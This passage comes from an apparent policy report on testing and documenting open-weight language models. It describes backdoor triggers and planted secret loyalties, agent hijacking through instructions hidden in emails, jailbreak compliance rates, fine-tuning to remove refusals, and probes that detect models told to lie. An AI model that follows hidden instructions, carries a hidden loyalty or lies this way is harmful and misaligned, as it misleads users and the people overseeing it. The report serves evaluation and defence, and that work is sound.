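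The trigger itself may still produce a distinct internal signal. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined language-switching backdoors in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and found internal features that separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. Some of these features only registered the trigger and did not control the response. But the researchers already knew the trigger and could compare prompts with and without it, which an integrator can't do. Both studies involved harmless changes of language, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse the model's normal mechanisms in the same way.

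### Screening the data instead

All of these methods are attempts to work out from the finished model what somebody put into the training data. Checking the data may be easier. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that screening the training data exposed a planted loyalty that black-box tests of the model missed. The study didn't test white-box methods, so it doesn't show whether the weights would have been enough. Lamerton and Roger also warn that attackers may be able to craft data that passes screening, as the number lists that carried a love of cats suggest.

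The third party has the welfare conversations and could screen them before publishing its model, without releasing them. A few lines in the model card about how it screened them and what it found would help the firm, if the firm has reason to believe the third party.

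## Independent tests of released models

It is hard to recover a model's training data or a hidden trigger from its weights. Published weights are most useful for measuring how the model behaves, which is much easier. An integrator can discover that a model gives wrong advice about housing without knowing what data it was trained on.

### What an integrator can do with its own copy

The benefits-advice firm can privately test the exact file it will deploy, using questions from real clients. If it rewrites its instructions to the model and reruns the same 2,000 questions, it can attribute any sizeable change in the score to the new instructions, because the model hasn't changed. A regulator or a rival can download the same file and check the result, and neither they nor the firm need the developer's permission.

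The firm integrating the model can also fine-tune its copy to learn how little retraining it takes to remove the model's refusals. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, recommends testing models this way before release. The institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* explains that tests of inputs and outputs can't measure the risk from people modifying a model, so auditors should fine-tune it and see how harmful it can become.

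### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

Some of the most detailed public tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), but it published most of its evaluations under the old name.

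In September 2025, CAISI released results for three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1). It compared them with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that the testers ran DeepSeek's weights on their own machines instead of using its online service.

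NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, but the security results matter more to an integrator. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email, that the model reads while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow such instructions. In the simulation, some of these agents sent phishing emails or gave away login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A firm whose benefits assistant will read letters that clients upload has to test for hijacking.

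The tests had a political purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". MeriTalk noted that CAISI called the results preliminary. Anyone who suspects bias can rerun the public benchmarks on the same DeepSeek weights.

Results can also vary by language. In November 2025, CAISI tested how often Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. Its answers agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese but only 7% in English. A firm whose clients write in Polish or Urdu therefore can't rely on tests in English.

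In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found that the model did better on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose than on CAISI's own. V4 was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, in DeepSeek's results, but with GPT-5, which was about eight months old, in CAISI's. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks beforehand, so it didn't pick them for their results.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
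|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimate) |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly private | 79% | 63% | 46% |

V4 was one point behind Opus 4.6 on GPQA-Diamond and 16 or 17 points behind on the two benchmarks with private questions. V4's training data may have included some of the public questions. But V4 was also 14 points behind on the hacking challenges, which are public, so the gap may partly reflect weaknesses in areas that DeepSeek's report didn't cover.

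### Findings that the developers' documents lacked

GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, is the clearest case of outside testing making up for missing documentation. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares Z.ai's published results with CAISI's own. CAISI also tested hacking ability, agent security and safeguards, for which Z.ai had published no results.

CAISI measured hacking ability with ExploitBench, in which a model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the possible milestones, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for GPT-5.5. To test agent security, CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, delivered through emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded. Attacks that an automated system developed specifically for GLM-5.2 did eventually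 succeed, though it resisted longer than other open-weight models.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added a jailbreak. But it never refused in 10 tasks that involved building a working attack step by step without a stated malicious purpose. A tester who tried only the 30 openly malicious requests would have overestimated the model's safeguards.

UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and, like CAISI, found that it performed similarly on narrow hacking tasks to Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026. Agreement between two testers is good evidence, and outsiders can get it without the developer's cooperation.

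The other developers' documents did include some safety information. According to Parameter, DeepSeek disclosed that people could jailbreak R1 and V3, and both models scored slightly above their rivals in the company's own benchmark tests. CAISI's external evaluation in 2025 was less favourable, finding DeepSeek's models far easier to jailbreak than American ones. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it published scores on two hacking benchmarks. It also held back the weights for two weeks while security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

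In its safeguards comparison for GLM-5.2, CAISI left on the extra filters that American developers put around their closed models but added none to the Chinese models, because an integrator that hosts an open-weight model gets no such filters with it. The comparison is fair for a firm choosing between suppliers, but it doesn't show how much of the difference in results comes from the models themselves.

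CAISI also needed Z.ai's documentation to test GLM-5.2 properly. It used the settings Z.ai recommended and, for the mathematics tests, a prompt Z.ai supplied. Without the prompt, scores were 5–10% lower. CAISI then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its set-up. The benefits-advice firm may have no recommended settings for the third party's fine-tune and no published scores to reproduce. If that model does badly, the cause could be the model or the firm's set-up.

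Even experienced testers get slightly different scores for the same model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives GLM-5.2 24% on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4% in CAISI's own assessment the same month.

### How much access to a model's internals helps

Most of these tests require only the model's answers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much an auditor gains from also seeing inside the model. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained for one kind of audit. They varied the number of queries, the size of the probe (their measure of computing power) and the probe's access to the model. With the least access, the probe received only the final answer. Greater access added the model's confidence in that answer, and then the activity of the model's layers,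 starting with the one nearest the output.

In the first task, the probe had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, measured as the gap between its average predictions for each group. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of various sizes. For reasonably large probes, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between average outputs, so the outputs already contain the information needed to estimate it. If the benefits-advice firm wants to know whether its assistant treats disabled claimants worse, it should spend its time writing more test questions.

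The second task was to catch a dishonest developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Access to internals mattered most in this task. The probe's score is its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. With only the final answer, the probe scored about 0.50, no better than guessing. Adding the model's confidence raised the score by 0.08 on average, the last layer added another 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the first layer added 0.05. An integrator with its own copy of the weights doesn't face this problem, because it sends its questions to the model directly.

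The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. In some conversations, the system prompt told the model to lie about whether a statement was true. The probe's input included the question and the answer but not the system prompt. Access to the layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with access to that layer scored 0.92 after training on 100 conversations, slightly higher than the 0.90 scored by a probe trained on 3,000 conversations without it. A probe with access to the layer and all 3,000 conversations scored 0.98.

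However, the probes had mostly learned to recognise one kind of lie. With the most access and data, they averaged 0.99 on the kind they were trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. In one test, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance on lies in which a model under pressure chose a different answer from its usual one. Training on more conversations usually made results on unfamiliar lies slightly worse. An integrator doesn't know what kind of lie its model might tell, so 0.67 is probably a better guide than 0.99 to how well a probe would work in practice.

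Goyal and colleagues use "data" to mean the number of queries. They did not measure the value of documentation or training data, and they list both as things that later studies could vary. They cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. The successful team had both the weights and the training data, so the exercise can't show whether the weights alone would have been enough.

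### Train-test overlap

A test score can mislead if the test questions were in the model's training data. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and a model can answer 60% of questions that are new to it. If 200 of the questions were in its training data and it gets 95% of those right, it answers 190 of them and 480 of the other 800, for a score of 67%. Another model that scored 64% with none of the questions in its training data would look worse, although it is better at new questions.

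In general,

score = (1 − c) × a + c × m

where c is the share of questions the model has seen, a is its accuracy on new questions and m is its accuracy on familiar ones. The tester observes only the score. If m is 95%, a score of 67% could mean that the model saw nothing and has a true accuracy of 67%, or that it saw 40% of the questions and has a true accuracy of about 48%. A developer who states which questions were in the training data resolves this at once, because the tester can leave them out.

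Detecting overlap between a benchmark and the training data from the model alone is a form of membership inference, so here too the tester can't establish the method's false-positive rate for that benchmark. A model that recites long questions and their answers word for word has almost certainly seen them, but it may also have seen others that it can't recite.

One check for whether a model was trained on a benchmark has a known false positive rate. If the benchmark's questions are in random order and the model wasn't trained on the file, the published order is no more likely than any other to give the lowest loss. The tester can compare the model's loss on the published order with its loss on 999 random orders. The probability that the published order has the lowest loss by chance is 1 in 1,000. This check would miss questions that the developer had shuffled, reworded or collected separately.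 It also doesn't measure how much training on the questions raised the model's score.

How often each of these methods succeeds depends on how many times the developer trained on each question and in what form. The integrator usually doesn't know this, so it has no reliable detection rate, and a test that finds nothing doesn't show that a score is sound.

New questions are a better solution. *EvalSafetyGap*, which brings together 373 studies, reports warnings that benchmarks can overstate a model's abilities unless testers protect, update or redesign them. The benefits-advice firm can write its 2,000 questions after the model's release and keep them private. This will give the firm a trustworthy score for its own task but won't show whether the developer's published scores were inflated.

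### Rare failures

Tests with new questions can still miss rare failures. If the assistant gave no dangerous answers to 2,000 representative questions, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, at the 95% confidence level. That would be about 1,500 dangerous answers in a million conversations. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

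Published results often leave out this kind of uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results.

### What repeating the tests would cost

Computing costs are modest. In its longer tests, CAISI caps the number of tokens a model may use on each task, counting output tokens in full and input tokens at a discount. The estimates below assume that every task reaches its cap and that tokens cost $3.48 per million, DeepSeek's listed price for V4 Pro's output.

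| Test | Tokens allowed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, 285 hacking challenges | 1 million each | $990 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, 489 software repairs | 500,000 each | $850 |
| Simulated attack on a company network, 10 attempts | 100 million each | $3,500 |
| The firm's own 2,000 benefits questions | 1,000 each (assumed) | $7 |

UK AISI and CAISI included the network attack in their tests of Kimi K3. A run would probably cost well under $3,500, because many of the tokens in such a long run are input tokens, which cost less than output tokens. The firm's 8-billion-parameter model would also be cheaper to run than V4 Pro.

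Staff time costs more. An engineer who needed six weeks to set up the tests and check the results would cost $24,000 at $100 an hour. A benefits adviser who spent two minutes checking each of the 2,000 answers would need 67 hours, or about $2,000 at $30 an hour. These rates and times are rough assumptions, but staff time would remain the main expense even if the true figures were half as high.

The firm cannot buy access to some tests. CAISI keeps PortBench and its hijacking and safeguards benchmarks private, and a developer may never have published the questions from its in-house tests. The firm would have to write substitutes, which requires knowing what to look for, and so would every other integrator of the same model. If 100 integrators each spent $25,000, they would spend $2.5 million in total, much of it on repeating tests whose results the developer may already have.

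### Why old results may not fit a modified model

Documentation can't replace testing either, because people modify models after the developer has tested them. In their review of open-weight models, Casper and colleagues explain that fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour in relatively safe models, even when the new training data is harmless. They add that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

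Deliberate tampering takes very little training. Some developers use fine-tuning methods that make a model resist it, but UK AISI reports that a few dozen training examples can undo the current methods within minutes. The third party trained its model on 100 million tokens of welfare conversations, which would be 100,000 conversations at 1,000 tokens each. These were presumably harmless, but the third party can't assume that the original developer's safety results still hold.

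A developer's own updates raise the same problem. GLM-5.3 has the same design as GLM-5.2 but went through more training, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 now leads open-weight models on the research group Epoch AI's hacking index. An integrator that moved to GLM-5.3 but relied on CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 would underestimate what the new model can do.

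CAISI's results are similarly limited as a measure of misuse risk. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals intact and didn't test versions with the refusals removed. It describes its safeguards results as a lower bound because they measure only how easily people could misuse the model through prompts.

Some safety measures survive fine-tuning better than others, and documentation can show which ones a developer used. In research by UK AISI, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, removing harmful material from the training data was over ten times more effective at resisting malicious fine-tuning than defences added after training. However, Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering didn't work on gpt-oss. They say precise comparisons are difficult because model cards often omit facts such as how much data the developer filtered out.

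The firm can get more from an evaluation record by combining it with the weights. Suppose the original developer reports that its model refused 95 of 100 harmful requests, and publishes the requests and settings. The firm can run the same test on the original model. If the model again refuses 95, the firm's set-up is probably right, and it can then test the third party's version. If that version refuses only 60, the original record was accurate but doesn't apply to the modified model. Without the record, the firm could still compare the two models on its own questions, but it would have no published result to check its set-up against.

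## Audits of what developers document

The benefits-advice firm can check its test set-up against the original developer's results only if the developer has published them. Several research teams have measured how much developers publish about their models. They read model cards and technical reports but did not inspect the models, so they usually could not tell what a developer had actually done.

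### Model cards on Hugging Face

Almost every popular model has a model card. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026 and counted four kinds of information.

| Information | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| Acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

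The 75.2% is probably generous. To find safety content, the researchers searched the cards for keywords based on a NIST list of risks from generative AI. One search term for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers was any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that mentioned its model's reasoning capabilities would match. An instruction to set up a Python environment would match a term for environmental impact. The weapons category matched 256 cards, many of which may not mention weapons. A keyword search also can't distinguish "we tested the model for bias" from "we did not test the model for bias".

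The 21.2% figure may be too low. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but Chae and colleagues left it out because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Including Qwen's 19.2% of the sample would raise the share to about 40%. However, an integrator who read only the card and the licence would not know the policy existed.

Chae and colleagues found no tendency for more popular models to have more thorough cards. Downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the number of safety keywords. The developer mattered more, with cards from Meta and Google tending to contain many keywords and cards for Qwen models few. All 500 models were among the most popular on a site with more than two million, so this result doesn't rule out a difference between popular models and obscure ones.

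Other studies suggest that the difference is large. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems*, identified 456,545 models on Hugging Face that were ready to use in June 2024. Developers had documented an evaluation for about 15.9% of them and risks for 2.2%. The paper cites a Hugging Face study in which people found that the risks section of a model card took the longest to complete and was the hardest. Stalnaker, in *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, collected data on 760,460 models in July 2024 and found a machine-readable licence for only 37.8%. The studies used different dates and methods, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, the third party's fine-tune, with its few lines of text, looks more like a typical model on the site than one of the top 500.

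### Influence that leaves no trace in the weights

Chae and colleagues also criticise the content of the cards, many of which contain warnings such as "may generate harmful content" but no explanation of what the developer tested or when the model failed. A statement that the model gave wrong answers to 37 of 500 questions, mostly about housing support, would be much more useful to the benefits-advice firm than a warning that the model "may make mistakes about benefits".

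The paper's other main criticism concerns hidden heritage, the undisclosed influence of other models. This influence can come through feedback as well as text. For example, a developer can have an existing model rate the new model's answers during training. If the rating model gives confident answers higher scores, the new model will learn to sound confident, even when it should refer a claimant to the local benefits office.

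The firm could find overconfidence by testing for it, but it tests only for faults it has thought of. If it knew which model had rated the answers, it could also test for that model's known faults, but it couldn't identify the model by comparing weights. However, Chae and colleagues argue from plausible mechanisms and did not measure how often undisclosed influence has made a model less safe.

A proposed "safety card" would list the models that wrote training data or gave feedback, estimate how much of the data came from them, and state whether people had checked the feedback. In the template, this information is strongly recommended, while benchmark results are optional. This priority makes sense for integrators, who can run benchmarks on their own copies but can't reliably work out which other models contributed to training.

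### Open and closed developers compared

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no criteria covering the resources that went into each company's flagship model, the model itself and how people use it. Based on the published scores, the five companies with open-weight flagships met about 50 of the criteria on average, while the eight with closed flagships met about 35.

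Scores varied widely around the open-weight average. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, and IBM's 95 was the highest score in the Index's three editions. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which are much more influential among open-weight developers, averaged only 30. Stanford CRFM's summary of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists DeepSeek at 32 and Alibaba at 26.

The three also differed from the leading closed developers in what they disclosed. The figures below are the percentages of criteria each company met in four categories.

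| Category | IBM (open) | Alibaba (open) | DeepSeek (open) | Meta (open) | Anthropic (closed) | OpenAI (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the model | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Properties of the training data | 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Risks | 100% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Measures to reduce risks | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 80% | 80% |

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, the three popular open-weight developers, did best on information about the model, such as its size and architecture. Integrators could get much of this from the download anyway. The three did worse than Anthropic and OpenAI on information about risks and the measures taken against them, which the weights don't contain. Only four of the 13 companies had tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Alibaba,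 DeepSeek and Meta each met one of the five criteria on training data, by stating how much data they had used.

The average score across companies fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Much of the drop may be because the test became harder, since Wan and colleagues introduced 55 new criteria and left only nine of the old ones unchanged. But some companies also disclosed less, such as AI21 Labs, which published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

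Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data. But IBM met every criterion on training data, so a company can disclose this information.

### What releases disclose about pretraining

The Index scores one model per company. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) uses 24 of the Index's criteria to compare 41 releases from 17 model families, up to August 2026. It covers only pretraining, the stage an integrator can learn least about from the weights. Each release gets one point for each criterion its documents fully meet.

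They divided the releases into 27 open-weight and 14 open-source models. The table shows how many in each group met some of the criteria.

| Criterion | Open-weight (27) | Open-source (14) |
|---|---|---|
| Stages of pretraining | 27 | 14 |
| Amount of data | 23 | 14 |
| Purpose of each step in processing the data | 14 | 14 |
| Earlier models it derives from, or a statement that there are none | 8 | 9 |
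| Methods of acquiring the data | 5 | 14 |
| Five largest public datasets | 1 | 8 |
| Share of each language | 2 | 0 |
| Share of each subject area or type of source | 0 | 3 |
| Enough detail to obtain the same data | 0 | 14 |
| Overlap between training data and tests | 0 | 0 |
| **Average score out of 24** | **5.19** | **16.07** |

Developers of open-weight models usually stated how much training data they had used but not what was in it. The benefits-advice firm could easily learn that a model's training data contained 15 trillion tokens, but rarely whether government websites were a major source. The amount of data also doesn't show whether the rules in it are out of date.

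The criteria are strict, so a developer can score zero on one even if it published relevant information. To get the point for train-test overlap, which can inflate test scores, a developer must report the overlap for every capability test whose results it publishes. For Llama 3.1, Meta looked for runs of eight tokens that appeared in both the training data and the test questions. It published overlap results for important benchmarks but not for all of them, so it got no point. The analysis would still be useful to an integrator interested in one of the benchmarks Meta covered.

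Meta also disclosed that pretraining used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost four times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Islam and Zaman gave no point for this because Meta did not explain how it measured or estimated the figure. No release met the criterion for outside access to the data, not even those whose developers provide the data or instructions for obtaining it. This is presumably because the criterion requires the developer to name an independent organisation that has access.

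GPT-5.6 did the first round of scoring. Both researchers then checked every decision, but the second could see the first's decisions, so their agreement was not measured independently. Differences of a point or two between models may therefore mean little. The sample also favours well-documented models, because almost every model needed a technical report to be included. It excludes ordinary fine-tunes, so the third party's model would not have qualified.

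### How information disappears between releases

The researchers also compared each release with the one before it in the same family. Scores fell in 11 of 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. In total, the later releases lost 38 points and gained 28.

Meta's Llama family scored 10, then 6, then 8. The table includes every criterion on which the three releases differed.

| Information | Llama 1 | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 |
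|---|---|---|---|
| Methods of acquiring the data | Yes | No | No |
| Five largest public datasets | Yes | No | No |
| Use of data from Meta's own products | No | Yes | No |
| How and why Meta processed the data (three criteria) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Share of each language | No | Yes | No |
| Duration of training | Yes | No | No |
| Number and type of processors | Yes | No | Yes |
| Owner of the processors | No | Yes | Yes |

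For Llama 1, Meta named seven sources and gave the share of each. Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, supplied 67%, and C4, a filtered set of web text, supplied 15%. GitHub, Wikipedia and books supplied 4.5% each, the research repository arXiv 2.5% and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange 2%. For Llama 2, Meta described the data only as a new mix of publicly available sources. For Llama 3.1, it gave shares only for four broad types of content: 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. "General knowledge" could include benefit rules from any country and any year.

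Anyone can still read the Llama 1 report, but a firm that uses Llama 3.1 can't assume that 4.5% of the model's training data came from Wikipedia just because that was true of Llama 1. Islam and Zaman counted information from an earlier report only if the developer had stated that it still applied. Some of the 38 losses may therefore be cases in which the developer did the same thing again without saying so.

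A total score can stay the same even when the documentation changes. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two open-source models, both scored 17. OLMo 3's documents added details of web crawling, the types of source and the hardware, but no longer met the criteria for disclosing total compute, who owned the processors and which models it was derived from.

DeepSeek's scores fell from 6 for its first three releases to 5, 4 and then 3 for V4-Flash. The last point it lost was for ancestry, which left points only for the amount of data, the stages of pretraining and their objectives.

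Islam and Zaman recommend that developers state with each release which earlier descriptions still apply and which have changed. This would take very little work. For example, an integrator that read "we used the same data as for version 2, plus web pages collected since then" would know which parts of the old report it could rely on.

### Why open-source models score higher

The difference of almost 11 points between the open-source and open-weight averages comes partly from the definitions, as Islam and Zaman acknowledge. They classified a release as open-source if its developer provided substantial access to the training code, and either to the training data or to information for reproducing it. Two of the 24 criteria award points for the same things, and all 14 open-source releases met both, while no open-weight release met either. Without those two criteria, the open-source average would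 be 14.07 out of 22 and the open-weight average 5.19.

Four more criteria favour the open-source group. They cover data from the developer's own products and data licensed from other companies. A developer that used neither can earn these points by saying so, which is easy for a team that trained only on public datasets. The open-source releases averaged 3.86 points on these four criteria and the open-weight releases 0.19. Leaving them out as well would reduce the averages to about 10.2 and 5.0 out of 18, and the gap between them would be less than half the original.

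All 14 open-source developers explained how they carried out each step of their data processing, compared with six of the 27 open-weight developers. If a developer had filtered out web pages containing national insurance numbers, for example, the benefits-advice firm would be more likely to learn this about an open-source model.

### Safeguards that developers report

Casper and colleagues looked for five safeguards, including filtering, in developers' technical reports and model cards. They examined ten popular language models released in 2025, each from a different organisation, and six image and video models known for their use in deepfakes.

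| Safeguard | Language models that mention it (of 10) | Image and video models that mention it (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data for safety | 6 | 2 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Testing the model after deliberate tampering | 1 | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 | 0 |
| Methods for tracing copies and modified versions | 0 | 0 |

Only OpenAI reported tampering tests, publishing a separate paper about fine-tuning its gpt-oss models to make them more dangerous. IBM's documentation for Granite 3.3 had a section on filtering, while Alibaba and Google each wrote one to three sentences about it for Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The documents for DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five safeguards.

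Casper and colleagues measured only how much developers had written about their safeguards, not whether the safeguards worked. They stress that "no mention" doesn't mean a developer did nothing. A developer may have used a safeguard without describing it, or may have decided that no available method was good enough. The second explanation is plausible for tamper-resistant training, since outsiders can undo current methods with little fine-tuning.

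Some practices have changed since the researchers collected these documents in October 2025. For example, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks, which was a simple form of staged release.

The Transparency Index gives some evidence about how often a gap in documentation means that the information doesn't exist. Wan and colleagues sent each company its provisional score and invited corrections. The replies raised scores by 9.7 points on average, and AI21 Labs gained 19. At least some of the missing information therefore existed, either inside the companies or in public sources that the researchers had overlooked.

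Finding public information is difficult even for specialists. Wan and colleagues searched for information on six companies that did not submit their own reports, and had an AI agent do the same. For each company, the agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 of the 100 criteria, and the researchers found material that the agent had missed on an average of eight. The researchers' search took weeks of work. A small firm would probably find less, and public information is of little use to a firm that can't find it.

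### Whether the documents are accurate

These audits give a false statement the same credit as a true one. If Meta had invented the 67% figure for Common Crawl, Llama 1 would still have earned its points. Checking accuracy requires other methods, such as rerunning a developer's tests, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2.

Some errors are visible without running the model. Stalnaker traced the base models that developers had named on Hugging Face and found 675 models listed as their own ancestors. In 16,477 cases, the developer gave the base model's name but not its owner's. The name alone may not identify the model. "roberta-base" usually means a well-known model from Facebook, but 39 other models on the site had the same name. In 1,416 cases, the developer had entered a model in the field for training datasets. That could be a mistake, or the developer may have trained on the other model's output.

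Published weights can resolve some of these ambiguities. If a model card names "roberta-base" without an owner, an integrator could compare the model's weights with those of all 40 candidates. This would work well if the candidates were trained independently, but not if most were copies or light fine-tunes of Facebook's model. A tool that fills in an AIBOM from the model card would copy the ambiguous name.

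The developer may not have written the card. Stalnaker found that Hugging Face staff had written the cards for two Microsoft models because Microsoft had not, and had disclosed this in the cards. An integrator should not treat such a card as the developer's account of what it did.

Performance claims can be wrong too. Chae and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jiang and colleagues of how people reuse models from Hugging Face. The study found a significant gap between the performance developers claimed and what independent users achieved. Exaggeration could explain such a gap, but so could differences in the users' data or settings.

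### Whether integrators use documentation

Better documentation helps only if people read it, and most of the evidence on whether they do is indirect. One OpenAI model that links images with text had 5.8 million downloads when Stalnaker collected the data, although its model card was almost empty. Its users may have relied on OpenAI's research papers or tried the model to see whether it worked. Automated systems can also download the same model many times, so the figure isn't a count of separate decisions to do without a model card.

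Competition between developers may discourage documentation. Chakraborti and colleagues studied 789 entries on a popular Hugging Face leaderboard, which ranked language models by their benchmark scores. The higher-scoring models were less likely to have documentation of their risks and limitations. In a separate analysis of 7,903 models, those with a documented evaluation were much more likely to have documented risks, so the leaderboard result is not explained by a general neglect of risks among developers who evaluate their models. A possible explanation is that high-ranking models attract users by their rank alone, so their developers have less to gain from describing the models' faults.

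Business customers may demand more transparency than consumers do. In the Transparency Index, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored, on average, more than twice as high as the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business takes on some of the risk of any model it builds into a product, so it asks more questions. But four companies are too few to establish this, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39. One company that declined to take part argued, however, that this type of transparency was inappropriate for companies focused on business customers.

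Experiments can provide better evidence than these comparisons, because well-documented models may differ from others in many ways. If researchers added fuller model cards to some models and left similar models alone, a larger rise in downloads for the first group would suggest that documentation attracts users. Chakraborti and colleagues cite work by Liang and colleagues on whether comprehensive documentation makes models more popular. But a rise in downloads would not show that anyone had read the section on risks. To test whether integrators use that section, researchers could give several groups the same model with different cards and count how many of its faults each group found before launch.

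Doubts about whether people read disclosures are also an argument against requiring them. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that nutrition labels and privacy notices often fail to inform their intended readers and still cost companies money. They reply that integrators have more technical expertise than ordinary consumers. This is probably true of a bank with its own AI team, but less so of a small benefits-advice firm. A one-page card with specific test results would help such a firm more than a long form.

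It is also unclear how much harm the gaps in documentation have caused. None of these audits linked a missing record to a particular failure, and Chae and colleagues list the effect of better documentation on misuse as an open question. They suggest following models over time and comparing misuse of well-documented and poorly documented ones. Researchers would have to allow for popularity, because a model with a million users will probably be involved in more incidents than one with a hundred, even if it is better documented.

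## Supply-chain incidents in open-source software

The audits of model documentation did not link missing records to particular failures, but investigators have traced several failures of open-source software in detail. Open-source developers publish their source code, the readable text that programmers write. Supporters have long argued that this makes software safer because anyone can inspect it. Six incidents between 2018 and 2026 show some of the circumstances in which people do or do not inspect the code.

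Programmers build most software from packages, pieces of code that other people publish on registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). Many packages need further packages, known as dependencies. As *The anatomy of the event-stream attack* explains, a modern application can have hundreds or thousands of dependencies, so its own developers wrote only a small part of its code. The benefits-advice firm would need such packages just to load and run its model.

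Publishing code can fail to protect users if nobody reads it, if the file people install doesn't match the published source, or if users don't know that they have the code. Component lists and build records help with the last two problems, but they don't ensure that anyone reads the code. A component list, such as an SBOM, helps users find out what they have. A build record helps them spot mismatched files because it links a file to the source code and the automated process that produced it.

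### How the XZ Utils backdoor worked

XZ Utils is a set of free data-compression tools for Linux and similar systems. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Its main developer, Lasse Collin, maintained it as an unpaid hobby.

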